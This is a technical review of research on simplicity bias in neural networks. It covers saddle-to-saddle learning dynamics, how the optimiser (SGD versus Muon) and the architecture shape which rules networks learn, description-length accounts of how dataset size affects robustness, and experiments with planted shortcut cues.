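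The argument starts with the best function that a one-unit network can compute. A wider network can compute the same function by leaving its other units at zero, and the gradient is zero there too. For the wider network, this is usually a saddle point, because using the other units could reduce the error further. Gradient descent also preserves certain patterns in the weights. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. If the weights get close to such a pattern, they follow it to the next saddle point, where the network makes full use of one more unit, and the process repeats.

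The weights get close to these patterns when some weights grow much faster than others. In linear networks, this can happen because of the data, since the weights that fit its strong components grow first. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention used in transformers, it can happen because of the starting weights. Growth there depends on products of the weights, so the unit that starts largest grows much faster than the rest. The simplest equation of this kind is *dv/dt* = *v*². If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still below 0.04.

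Zhang and colleagues confirmed predictions based on this distinction in small simulations. Giving all the components equal strength removed every plateau but the first in linear networks, while the attention model kept its plateaus. Adding units made little difference to the linear networks but shortened the plateaus in the attention model, because with more random starting values the largest ones lie closer together.

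Other theorists have reached related results under different assumptions. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study how deep networks leave a starting point near zero. Along the best escape route, the largest component of layer ℓ is at least ℓ<sup>1/4</sup> times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 at the sixteenth layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves, without assuming any particular structure in the data, that small starting weights produce a simplicity bias, but it does not identify which features the network learns.

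### Limits of the theory

Most of these results hold only when the starting weights are small. With large random weights, the error usually falls smoothly, without stages. At intermediate sizes, Zhang and colleagues still found solutions of roughly increasing complexity, but the plateaus were less distinct. The results also depend on the activation function. Networks of tanh units start out like linear ones, but gradient descent does not preserve the pattern their weights form, so they probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general.

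The mathematics also covers a narrow range of networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddle points and preserved patterns exist in deep networks, but they analyse movement between the saddle points only for two layers, and that analysis is partly heuristic. The exact formulas for the linear network assume squared error, uncorrelated inputs, tiny steps and starting weights that line up with the components of the data. Few working systems meet all these conditions.

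Even where the theory holds, it predicts the order in which a network learns patterns, not which patterns it ends up with. The linear network in the example eventually learns both components. An early pattern remains the only one only if training stops early or the pattern leaves little error to correct. In the example, each component accounts for a different output, so learning one doesn't reduce the error that drives learning of the other. When two cues predict the same label, the one the network learns first removes much of the error that would have driven it to learn the other.

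A function that needs few units can also be very hard to find. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study parity on *k* out of *D* inputs, where the learner does not know which inputs count. A network that already has the answer needs a number of units proportional to *k*, however large *D* is. But before training can begin to find it, the gradient has to contain some detectable information about which inputs count. For a class of idealised learners with fixed *k*, this requires approximately

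$$N\times R\;\approx\;D^{\,k-1}$$

where *N* is the number of examples and *R* measures how many genuinely different features the network starts with. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With *k* = 3, doubling the number of inputs quadruples the requirement. Gradient descent therefore favours patterns that already show up in the gradient, which are not always the ones that need the fewest units.

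### The order in which trained networks learn

A well-known example is spectral bias, described by Rahaman and colleagues in 2019, which is the tendency of networks to fit slow variations in a target before rapid ones. A network learning the sum of a slow wave and a fast wave usually matches the slow one first. *SimBa* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, attributes the preference for slow variations, or low frequencies, partly to architecture, including ReLU units, normalisation layers (which rescale the signals inside a network) and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output). The paper relies on the frequency analysis in *Neural Redshift*, which found the same preference in networks with random weights, so training cannot be its only source.

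A second set of measurements concerns the statistics of the data. The average brightness of each pixel is a first-order statistic, the covariance between two pixels is a second-order one, and higher orders involve three or more pixels. The distributional simplicity bias is the hypothesis that networks use lower-order statistics first. Belrose, Pope and colleagues tested this hypothesis in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) by training image classifiers on real photographs and periodically checking them on altered or artificial ones.

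Belrose and colleagues edited images of one class, such as airplanes, so that their means and covariances matched those of a second class, such as trucks. A classifier unaffected by the edit would almost never label these airplanes as trucks. Early in training, all the classifiers chose the second class more often than the 10% expected by chance, and one type did so more than 40% of the time after 1,024 of its 65,536 training steps. They also generated images that had the right means and covariances for their class but were otherwise as random as possible. On CIFAR-10 these images look nothing like airplanes or trucks, yet partly trained networks classified many of them correctly. Accuracy peaked earlier, and at a lower level, on images that matched only the first-order statistics. By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial images had often dropped below chance.

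For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words), of pairs, and so on. The team tested the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on text generated from these frequencies alone. The models' performance peaked on single-token text first and on pair text slightly later, both within about the first 256 training steps, and then got worse on both. The larger models later improved again. They had probably learned to pick up the statistics of a passage while processing it, since this ability appeared at about the same point in training.

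Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, used a different method to study higher-order interactions between tokens. They built transformers whose depth limits how many tokens can interact. Two layers allow interactions among up to 3 tokens, four layers up to 9, and six layers up to 33. They trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used them to produce "clones" of the stories that contain only interactions up to the chosen order. The two-layer clone includes the words "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

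The team then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on the real stories and tested it on the clones. For about the first 6,000 steps, its error was nearly the same on every clone. The error then largely leveled off after 10,000 steps on the two-layer clone and after 30,000 on the four-layer clone, but it was still falling at 100,000 on the six-layer clone. The errors of a small GPT-style model leveled off in the same order. Rende and colleagues caution that their sampling method may have left traces of the original stories in the clones.

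A cleaner test used artificial sequences with interactions among four tokens. The error of a three-layer model levelled off near the lowest value possible with two-token interactions, then near the lowest value possible with three-token interactions, before reaching the lowest value for four. The layers started to change one after another, beginning with the last. This closely matches the stages of the linear network, whereas the results on real text show only the order of learning.

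### What changes with Muon

Few developers now train large models with plain SGD. For years the usual choice was Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies an approximate version of the spectral update and adds momentum, meaning that each step carries over part of the previous ones. It trains networks quickly, and the developers of DeepSeek-V4, among others, have adopted it. According to the linear theory, Muon is faster because it avoids the saddle points, so the network skips the stages at which it has only a simple solution.

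Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether this affects which cue a network uses. They added one lit pixel to each MNIST image of a handwritten digit, in a position that identified the digit. In training, the pixel and the digit's shape each predicted the label perfectly. To see which cue a network relied on, they tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

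Small convolutional networks trained with SGD relied on the shape of the digit for much longer than those trained with Muon. By the end of training, when the digit and the pixel indicated different labels, the SGD network's predictions more often matched the digit and the Muon network's more often matched the pixel. This difference remained after 100 passes through the data. Simple classifiers fitted to the last hidden layer recovered either cue perfectly from both networks, so both had learned both cues but weighted them differently.

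The pixel is the simpler cue by description length, since a rule that looks up one of ten positions is much shorter than any rule for recognising handwriting. SGD nevertheless favoured the digit. Dragutinović and colleagues infer that the digit was the stronger cue at this brightness, and they tested the idea by brightening the pixel. As they did so, Muon overtook SGD on digit-only images. Brightening makes the pixel more available without changing its predictivity, which is already perfect. SGD concentrates on whichever cue is stronger, which helps its performance on digit-only images when that cue is the digit and hurts it when that cue is the pixel. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

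Earlier studies mostly blamed the simplicity bias of SGD for reliance on spurious features, cues that predict the label in training but not elsewhere. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks relied entirely on the simplest of several perfectly predictive features, whichever optimiser trained them. Vasudeva and colleagues later favoured Adam and Muon over SGD. In their comparison of SGD with Muon, 99% of the training samples contained a dominant spurious feature. The pixel experiment suggests that such results hold when the spurious feature is the strong one. They do not show that simplicity bias increases reliance on spurious features in general.

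A second experiment, on routing, had no spurious feature. The network was a toy version of a system that handles text, images and sound, with seven input domains and seven output domains. Each domain had its own encoder or decoder, and all of them shared one hidden layer. The task was always to turn four numbers into four fixed vectors, but each input domain coded the numbers differently. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output domains.

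Both SGD and spectral gradient descent fitted the 14 training pairings perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers for the other 35, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the minimum for the task. The spectral network memorised the training pairings and did badly on the rest. The networks probably differed because a shared solution receives updates from every pairing that uses it, so under SGD it grows faster than separate solutions for each pairing. Spectral gradient descent equalises the updates and removes that advantage.

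The evidence on transformers is much less robust. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested them on steps of −2. Models trained with SGD generalised to the new step, but those trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW did not. SGD also failed when the team used cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective for language models, and when they added layer normalisation or the feedforward layers that ordinary transformers have. Every experiment ran in minutes on a single processor. The results show that the choice of optimiser can determine which rule a network learns, but they are weak evidence that Muon makes large language models generalise worse.

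Dragutinović and colleagues argue that Adam, too, loses the stepwise growth of gradient descent. Yet Belrose and colleagues trained most of their image classifiers with AdamW and one type with SGD, and all of them used low-order statistics first. Stepwise growth and the early use of low-order statistics therefore seem to be at least partly separate kinds of simplicity bias, and an optimiser can weaken one without removing the other.

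### Architecture or optimiser

Researchers at first attributed simplicity bias mainly to SGD. They thought its random noise steered training towards solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. Later work attributed much of the bias to architecture. To separate the two effects, experimenters can draw random weights repeatedly without using an optimiser, keep only the networks that get every training example right, and compare them with trained networks. If both do equally well on new examples, the architecture must be responsible.

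Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained by SGD with randomly drawn networks that fit the training data, and found little difference in accuracy on new images. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result to the starting weights used for SGD. These were so large that the error almost vanished as soon as the training answers were right, and learning practically stopped. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, randomly drawn networks classified 82.8% of new images correctly, compared with 83.6% for SGD with the large starting weights and 96.3% for SGD with standard ones.

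Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks. Making them wider improved the SGD networks but had little effect on the randomly drawn ones, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Making them deeper harmed both kinds about equally, which suggests that the architecture causes the harm. These experiments all used very small training sets, because randomly drawn networks very rarely fit larger ones. Random guessing would get all of 32 yes/no answers right only about once in four billion tries.

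Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got further with a method from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the possible weights and becomes less likely to return to a combination of training and test accuracy the more often it has visited it. The walk therefore reaches rare combinations, which makes it possible to estimate how many networks have each one. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, with 30, 300 or 600 training images in ten classes. In general, the advantage of gradient training over random drawing shrank as the training set grew. That would explain why Peleg and Hein, with at most 32 images, found a large role for SGD, while Yang and colleagues, with much more data, found that typical random solutions often did as well as trained ones.

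Current evidence suggests that architecture explains much of a model's ability to generalise once there is a moderate amount of data, and that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. Six hundred images and two-valued weights are far from a modern system, so the trend could change at larger scales. We also can't assign fixed shares to the two causes, because their effects depend on each other. In Peleg and Hein's work, extra width helped only in combination with SGD, and in the theory of Zhang and colleagues, the architecture determines which differences in growth rate gradient descent can act on.

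These comparisons also use new images from the same source as the training set, so they cannot detect a difference in rules like the one between SGD and Muon in the pixel experiment.

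## How the amount of data changes which rule is learned

The number of training examples also affects which rule a network learns, even when the architecture, the optimiser and the source of the data stay the same. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression. The best rule under this principle is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to state the rule and to record the training labels with its help. The paper predicts that adding data can first make a model more robust to a change of environment and later less robust.

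### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

The record of the labels has two parts. The first states a rule *p*, and the second uses the rule to list the labels. As in the compression tests of Goldblum and colleagues, each label takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p(y|x)* bits, where *p(y|x)* is the probability that the rule gives it. Some of this cost comes from randomness in the labels and is the same for every rule. The rest, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the excess that comes from predicting less well than possible. Marty and colleagues model the learner as choosing the rule with the smallest expected total:

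$$\hat p_N=\arg\min_p\,\big[L(p)+N\cdot D(p)\big]$$

*L(p)* is the number of bits needed to state the rule, *D(p)* is the average excess per example, and *N* is the number of examples. For example, the rule that classifies Waterbirds images by their background has an excess of about 0.29 bits per image if it is always 95% confident. The bits needed to state a rule are counted only once, but the excess adds up with every example.

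The following numbers are invented. A shortcut takes 100 bits to state and has an excess of 0.30 bits per example. A robust rule takes 1,000 bits and has an excess of 0.05. A third rule, which uses every environment-specific cue, takes 5,000 bits and has no excess.

| Rule | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 20,000 | Total for 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 400 | 6,100 | 60,100 |
| Robust rule | 1,050 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
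| Every environment-specific cue | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The robust rule takes 900 more bits to state than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per example, so it needs fewer bits in total once there are more than 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples. The third rule takes another 4,000 bits to state and saves a further 0.05 bits per example, so it needs the fewest bits in total above 80,000 examples. The robust rule needs the fewest between those two dataset sizes, a range that Marty and colleagues call the robustness window.

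The third rule identifies the environment a case comes from and applies whatever relation between cues and labels holds there. A bird classifier using this rule might recognise individual nature reserves by their vegetation and use the mix of species at each one. It would do very well on the reserves in the training set but could fail at a new one. Beyond 80,000 examples, more data therefore harms robustness. An i.i.d. test would not reveal the problem, because predictions for new cases from the same source as the training data would still be improving.

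Both ends of the window depend on the environment. If more varied training data raised the shortcut's excess to 0.50 bits, the learner would choose the robust rule from 2,000 examples onward. If the environment-specific cues took 10,000 bits to describe, it would keep the robust rule until 180,000 examples. If the robust rule itself took more than about 4,180 bits to state, there would be no window, because that rule would never give the shortest total description. The learner would then go straight from the shortcut to the third rule.

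### Prequential coding

It is hard to say how many bits a rule inside a network takes. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) pointed out that writing out a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits. That is about 200 times as many as a plain list of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 needs.

Prequential (predictive sequential) coding, which never transmits the weights, produced much shorter codes. A sender and a receiver both have the images, but only the sender has the labels. They agree in advance on an untrained network and a training procedure. The sender transmits the first few labels without using the network, and both sides train identical copies of the network on them. The sender then uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels more briefly, and both sides train again. By the end, the receiver has all the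 labels and can reproduce the trained network. For CIFAR-10, this took 45,300 bits, compared with 166,000 for a plain list of the labels.

To isolate the cost of the rule, Marty and colleagues subtract what the labels would have cost if the final network had been available from the start:

$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-\log_2 p_i(y_i|x_i)+\log_2 p_N(y_i|x_i)\big]$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the network trained on the examples before the *i*-th, and *p<sub>N</sub>* is the final network. This measure is the area between the learning curve and its final level on a graph of error against the number of examples. Suppose a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples and 0.1 bits for each one after that. The area is then 90 bits. If the error drops only after 1,000 examples, the area is 900 bits, so a rule that takes more examples to learn counts as more complex.

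Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that, under one condition, the average excess in a prequential code is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. This connection isn't obvious, because every bit in a prequential code encodes a label. Their code for the weights gives short descriptions to weights that the training procedure often produces. The condition typically holds if the network fits its training labels almost perfectly and many other sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It fails if the network underfits, or if it memorises so strongly that the weights reveal the labels.

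Even where the proof applies, it gives only an upper limit, which may be far too high. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reports that prequential estimates are typically several times larger than those from another coding scheme. If every estimate in the invented example were three times too large, the predicted window would be 10,800 to 240,000 examples, while the true one would still be 3,600 to 80,000.

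### The test on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested their account on images of handwritten digits, where the task is to tell whether the digit is 5 or higher. The digit's shape is the robust cue, and its colour is a spurious one. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In one, high digits are red and low digits are green, and in the other the colours are reversed. A column of pixels at the right edge, called the watermark, identifies the environment. Each environment has its own bank of random watermark patterns, so a network has to memorise them to work out the label from the colour.

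The team tested the two ends of the window on separate datasets. For the lower end, they left out the watermark and took 75% of the images from one environment, so colour predicted the label 75% of the time and shape predicted it perfectly. For the upper end, they used 50 watermarks per environment and made the environments equally common, so colour alone was useless. They also flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the digits, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time, while colour and watermark together still gave the exact label.

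To predict the switching points, the team trained separate networks for each candidate rule on data in which they had shuffled everything the rule does not use. They got *L* from the learning curves and the penalty per example from the networks' error on the original data. They included partly trained networks as candidates because a crude version of the shape rule has a smaller penalty than a full one. The predicted switching point is the training-set size at which the lowest total penalty passes from a candidate that uses one cue to a candidate that uses another.

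They then trained new networks on the unshuffled data at many training-set sizes. To measure cue utilisation, or how much a network relies on a cue, they shuffled the cue's values across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. Swapping the backgrounds of bird photographs measures the same thing. The observed switching point is the training-set size at which the drop for one cue overtakes the drop for the other. As a second check, they used test sets in which only one cue predicted the label.

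The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across settings that varied in noise and number of watermarks. They were also close in absolute terms, so the prequential costs seem to be on roughly the right scale for this purpose. Adding noise to the colour made networks switch to shape earlier, and adding watermarks delayed the switch away from shape. In the upper-end experiment, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate training-set sizes and then fell, as predicted.

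### How much the match shows

The correlation is impressive, but the description lengths were measured on the same kind of network whose behaviour they predict, so a "simple" rule here means one that this network learns quickly. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, study nearly the same quantity and note that it changes with the training algorithm, so the same rule may have different description lengths under SGD and Muon. The test is still not circular, because the description lengths come from training on each cue alone, and they are used to predict which cue a network relies on when cues compete. It shows that separate learning curves can predict this choice, but not that networks minimise description length in any sense independent of the learner.

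If a rule's error is the same on the shuffled data as on the original data, its lowest total cost for *N* examples equals the area under its learning curve up to *N*. The theory therefore predicts a switch between two rules when the areas under their curves become equal. A simpler prediction, that the switch happens earlier, as soon as the curves cross, might do nearly as well. Marty and colleagues do not compare the two predictions.

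The cues were also separable by design, whereas real cues overlap and interact. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks shifted gradually and used both cues near the switching point. Because neither dataset contained all three rules, no network went through the full sequence from shortcut to robust rule to environment-specific cues. All the networks were small multilayer perceptrons, since each cost estimate requires training many networks from scratch.

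*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar trade-off but measures complexity with ordinary file compressors. In one of its tasks, a small transformer is trained on a fixed set of urns. It sees a series of balls from one urn and predicts the next ball. A memorising rule identifies which of the training urns the balls came from. A generalising rule uses the proportions of each kind of ball so far, which also works for new urns. The memorising rule fits the training data better, but its description has to include the list of urns.

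With a moderate number of urns, the transformers first generalised, then memorised after more training on fresh sequences. This resembles the upper end of the window. Adding urns, which lengthens the list, delayed the switch more than proportionally. The formula mixes the two rules' predictions, so it also accounts for the blending near a switch. Its weights correlated with the transformers' behaviour at 0.98 or more in three kinds of task.

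This is better evidence that complexity matters independently of how it is estimated, but the measure isn't fully independent of the learner. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three parameters to the transformers' outputs, and one of them sets how heavily complexity counts. Its fitted value was lower in wider networks, which also memorised more readily. The window may therefore depend on model size as well as the amount of data.

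### Training time and new sources of data

Marty and colleagues' formula has no term for training time, which matters when a team adds data without training for longer. Paren trained transformers on a parity rule with 18 inputs for 10,000 steps each. Test accuracy fell from 75.7% with 8,000 examples to 54.9% with 24,000 and 50.1% with 80,000. With 80,000 examples, accuracy on the training set was only 50.6%, so the transformer had failed to learn the rule in time rather than overfitted.

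When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, 80,000 examples gave perfect accuracy. On a harder parity task with 22 inputs, more data still slowed learning. Training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples but 77.1% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. Multilayer perceptrons improved steadily with more data even when the number of steps was fixed. The coloured-digit experiments used multilayer perceptrons and trained them until they stopped improving, so they were unlikely to reveal this effect.

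Extra data also often comes from a new source, which changes *D* as well as *N*. *When More is Less* (2023) compared models trained on chest X-rays from one or two hospitals, using four public collections and nine diagnostic labels. In 43% of settings, the model trained on two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both hospitals than a model trained on one. The paper attributes this to spurious correlations introduced by the second hospital. For example, if a disease is more common at one hospital, a model can use signs of where an image came from to predict the disease. Adding data can therefore harm robustness in practice, but these experiments don't test whether increasing the number of examples alone can do so.

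### Pretraining

Developers pretrain most current systems on a large general dataset, then fine-tune them on a particular task. Marty and colleagues argue that pretraining stores useful structure in the weights, which reduces the number of bits needed to state a complex rule during fine-tuning. If pretraining cut the robust rule in the invented example from 1,000 bits to 300, that rule would become preferable to the shortcut at 800 examples instead of 3,600. Donoway and colleagues make the related theoretical point that if a pretrained model already has the right rule among a few candidates, a single example may be enough to pick it out.

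Marty and colleagues do not test the argument, and it also applies to harmful rules. If pretraining also reduced the number of bits needed to encode the third rule from 5,000 to 1,500, the upper end of the window would fall from 80,000 examples to 24,000. A pretrained model would then both gain and lose robustness with fewer examples. The effect depends on which rules pretraining makes shorter to encode, and by how much.

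Some older experiments suggest that more pretraining data can lead a model to prefer grammatical rules over superficial ones. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, pretrained on different amounts of text. They fine-tuned each version on sentences that two rules classified identically. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a". They then tested the models on sentences where the rules disagreed. Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical features when the training data were unambiguous, but they strongly favoured the superficial rules when both fitted. The version pretrained on about 30 billion words chose the grammatical rules fairly often.

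The team also replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with ones that only the grammatical rule classified correctly. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these to adopt the grammatical rule. The extra sentences raise the superficial rule's *D*, and pretraining seems to reduce the increase needed. Lovering and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). They found that they could predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model from how easily the model can extract it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. These two factors correspond roughly to *L* and *N·D*.

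## Experiments that plant competing cues in the training data

When several cues predict the label, it is hard to tell which ones a trained network uses. Researchers therefore build datasets in which they control every cue. They make two or more cues predict the label, train a network, and then test it on inputs where one cue no longer predicts the label. If accuracy falls to chance, the network depended on that cue.

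In an early example, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained small networks to sort black-and-white images into three classes. One cue was a scatter of 27 pixels, spread evenly in one class, gathered at the centre in another and in the corner in the third. The other cue was a set of three symbols, such as two crosses and a plus sign, also made of 27 pixels. Networks trained on both cues scored 96% on images that contained only the scatter and 33%, which is chance, on images that contained only the symbols. Networks trained on the symbols alone scored 100%, so they could learn the symbols, but doing so took about 850 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the scatter.

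Removing a cue is a crude test because it also changes how the images look, which can itself lower accuracy. The accuracy of a network trained on the scatter alone fell from 99% to 79% when symbols appeared next to the scatter. Scrambling a cue avoids much of this problem because the cue still looks as it did in training. Marty and colleagues did this with the coloured digits by shuffling the cue's values across the test images.

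### A simple cue against many complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues scrambled cues in data with 50 coordinates, each of which determines the label on its own. In the first coordinate, the positive and negative examples lie on opposite sides of zero, so a single threshold separates them. In each of the other 49, the two classes alternate in five bands, called slabs, and separating them takes four thresholds. The team also rotated the data at random, so that no single input value corresponded to one coordinate.

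They measured performance mainly by AUC, which is 1 if the network's scores rank every positive example above every negative one and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. Scrambling the linear coordinate reduced AUC to about 0.5. Scrambling all the slab coordinates together left it at 1.0, even in a version with 249 of them. The scores themselves hardly changed, so the slabs had almost no effect on the network's confidence. When the team removed the linear coordinate from the training data, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

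The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks with one or two layers. For fully connected networks, the team also tried SGD, Adam and RMSProp (another optimiser with adaptive step sizes), each with four activation functions. They proved a similar result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. After a few training steps, this network classifies nearly all new examples correctly and gives almost no weight to the three-slab coordinate.

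For a more realistic test, Shah and colleagues built MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck. They trained four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121). Scrambling the digits reduced AUC to between 0.50 and 0.52, while scrambling the photographs left it at 1.00. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the test and found about 48% accuracy with scrambled digits and 99.9% with scrambled photographs.

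Two details of the original image experiment favoured the digits. GoogLeNet reached only 95.4% when it learned from the photographs alone, so for that network the digit was in practice the more predictive cue as well as the simpler one. Training also stopped once the loss fell below 0.01. The network could reach that loss using the digits alone, which left little error to make it learn from the photographs.

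A noisy version of the slab data provides stronger evidence. The linear coordinate could give the right answer for only 95% of examples, while each of the 49 slab coordinates was still perfect. The networks still used only the linear coordinate. They memorised most of the training examples that couldn't be classified correctly from it, and scored about 95% on new examples. These were the best results from 180 combinations of training settings for each network. The preference for a simple cue therefore reduced accuracy even in the training environment. Combining several networks didn't help in a similar test, because they all made the same mistakes.

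Wolnitza and Dellen's networks did change when the easy cue became less reliable. When 23% of the training images had a scatter from the wrong class, a network with 100 hidden units scored 85% from the symbols alone and 77% from the scatter alone. This fits the description-length account, in which every error a simple rule makes adds to the total description length, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

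The starting weights also affect which cues a network uses. Shah and colleagues took networks that already used the slabs and trained them further on data that included the linear coordinate. These networks still relied partly on the slabs but also began to use the linear coordinate. When training started from an even mixture of a slab network's weights and random weights, the trained network used only the linear coordinate.

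More recent work suggests that total reliance on one cue is less general than these results imply. Shah and colleagues compared optimisers only on the slab data. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared them on MNIST-CIFAR images in which the digit indicated the correct label 95% of the time, and concluded that Adam learns richer features than SGD and can do better when digit and photograph disagree. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks respond to the photographs if one considers only their top-ranked components. The networks may therefore learn more about the photographs than their answers show, as happened with the digit and the lit pixel.

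### Predictivity and availability varied separately

In MNIST-CIFAR the digits differ from the photographs in many ways, so the experiment cannot show what makes a cue easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built data in which they could set predictivity and availability independently. Each example starts from two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Each feature has a mean of +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with a variance of 1. Its predictivity is Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so predictivity rises with μ and reaches 90% at μ = 1.28. The team then multiplied each feature by an amplification factor and spread it across 100 input values. Amplification makes the feature larger in the input without changing how well it predicts the label.

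The two features are correlated and both carry information, so even the best possible classifier may rely partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with that classifier. Their reliance score runs from −1 for a model that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut. A network's shortcut bias is its score minus the best classifier's score, so a positive value means the network overuses the shortcut.

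When both features had a predictivity of 90%, an eight-layer network favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification of the shortcut, the network relied on it more than on the core feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks and much smaller in networks without nonlinear units. The team also made the core feature less available by passing it through several random nonlinear layers, which hid it more deeply in the input, and the networks again shifted towards the shortcut.

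In a version with images, the colours of a circle and a square encoded the two features. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, relied more on the larger shape, including when it was four times the size of the other but less predictive. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object.

Hermann and colleagues tested that idea on Waterbirds images. They varied the background's predictivity while keeping the bird's at 99%. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat fell much further than it would for the best classifier. The networks classified more of these birds correctly when the team enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey. None of these changes altered how often the background matched the bird, so availability must have caused the difference.

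### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

Theoretical explanations of these results use the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two inputs *x* and *x′*, it is the product of the gradients of the network's output *f* with respect to its weights ω:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\omega f(x)\cdot\nabla_\omega f(x')$$

The kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training. Learning then splits into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with its own eigenvalue λ. With squared error, the part of a pattern still unlearned at time *t* is proportional to e<sup>−λt</sup>. When a pattern with an eigenvalue of 4 has 2% of its error left, one with an eigenvalue of 1 has 37%.

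Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to calculate how sensitive a network with one hidden layer is to the scale of each feature. In a linear network, the sensitivity to both features is always equal. In a ReLU network, a more available shortcut has the greater influence if

$$a_s\mu_s>a_c\mu_c$$

where *a* is amplification and the subscripts stand for shortcut and core. A core feature with 90% predictivity has μ = 1.28, and a shortcut with 85% has μ = 1.04, so the shortcut wins once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. A shortcut with only 60% predictivity would need about five times the amplification.

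The derivation assumes an extremely wide network and very little scatter within each class, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. It also gives only the direction of the preference. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, from which we can infer little about the size of the difference in practice.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study shortcuts that arise because some groups of training examples are much larger than others. They define a network's features as eigenfunctions of the kernel and analyse a linear network trained on clusters of data. In the simplest case, the cluster centres are at right angles to one another. If cluster *k* has a share π<sub>k</sub> of the data and its centre is at distance 1 from zero, its eigenvalue and its final weight in the network's output are

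$$\lambda_k=v+\pi_k,\qquad |w_k|=\frac{\pi_k}{v+\pi_k}$$

where *v* is the average variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster contains 47.5% of the data and another 2.5%, as would happen if two equally common kinds of bird each appeared in their usual habitat 95% of the time. With *v* = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.125, so the network learns the larger cluster's direction 4.6 times as fast. The final weights are 0.83 and 0.20, so the imbalance remains after training. With *v* = 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.96. The lasting effect therefore depends on scatter within the clusters, which Hermann and colleagues assumed to be small.

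Lim and colleagues also address another possible explanation, that shortcuts arise because training pushes examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. In their setting, the preference persists even when a penalty limits this effect.

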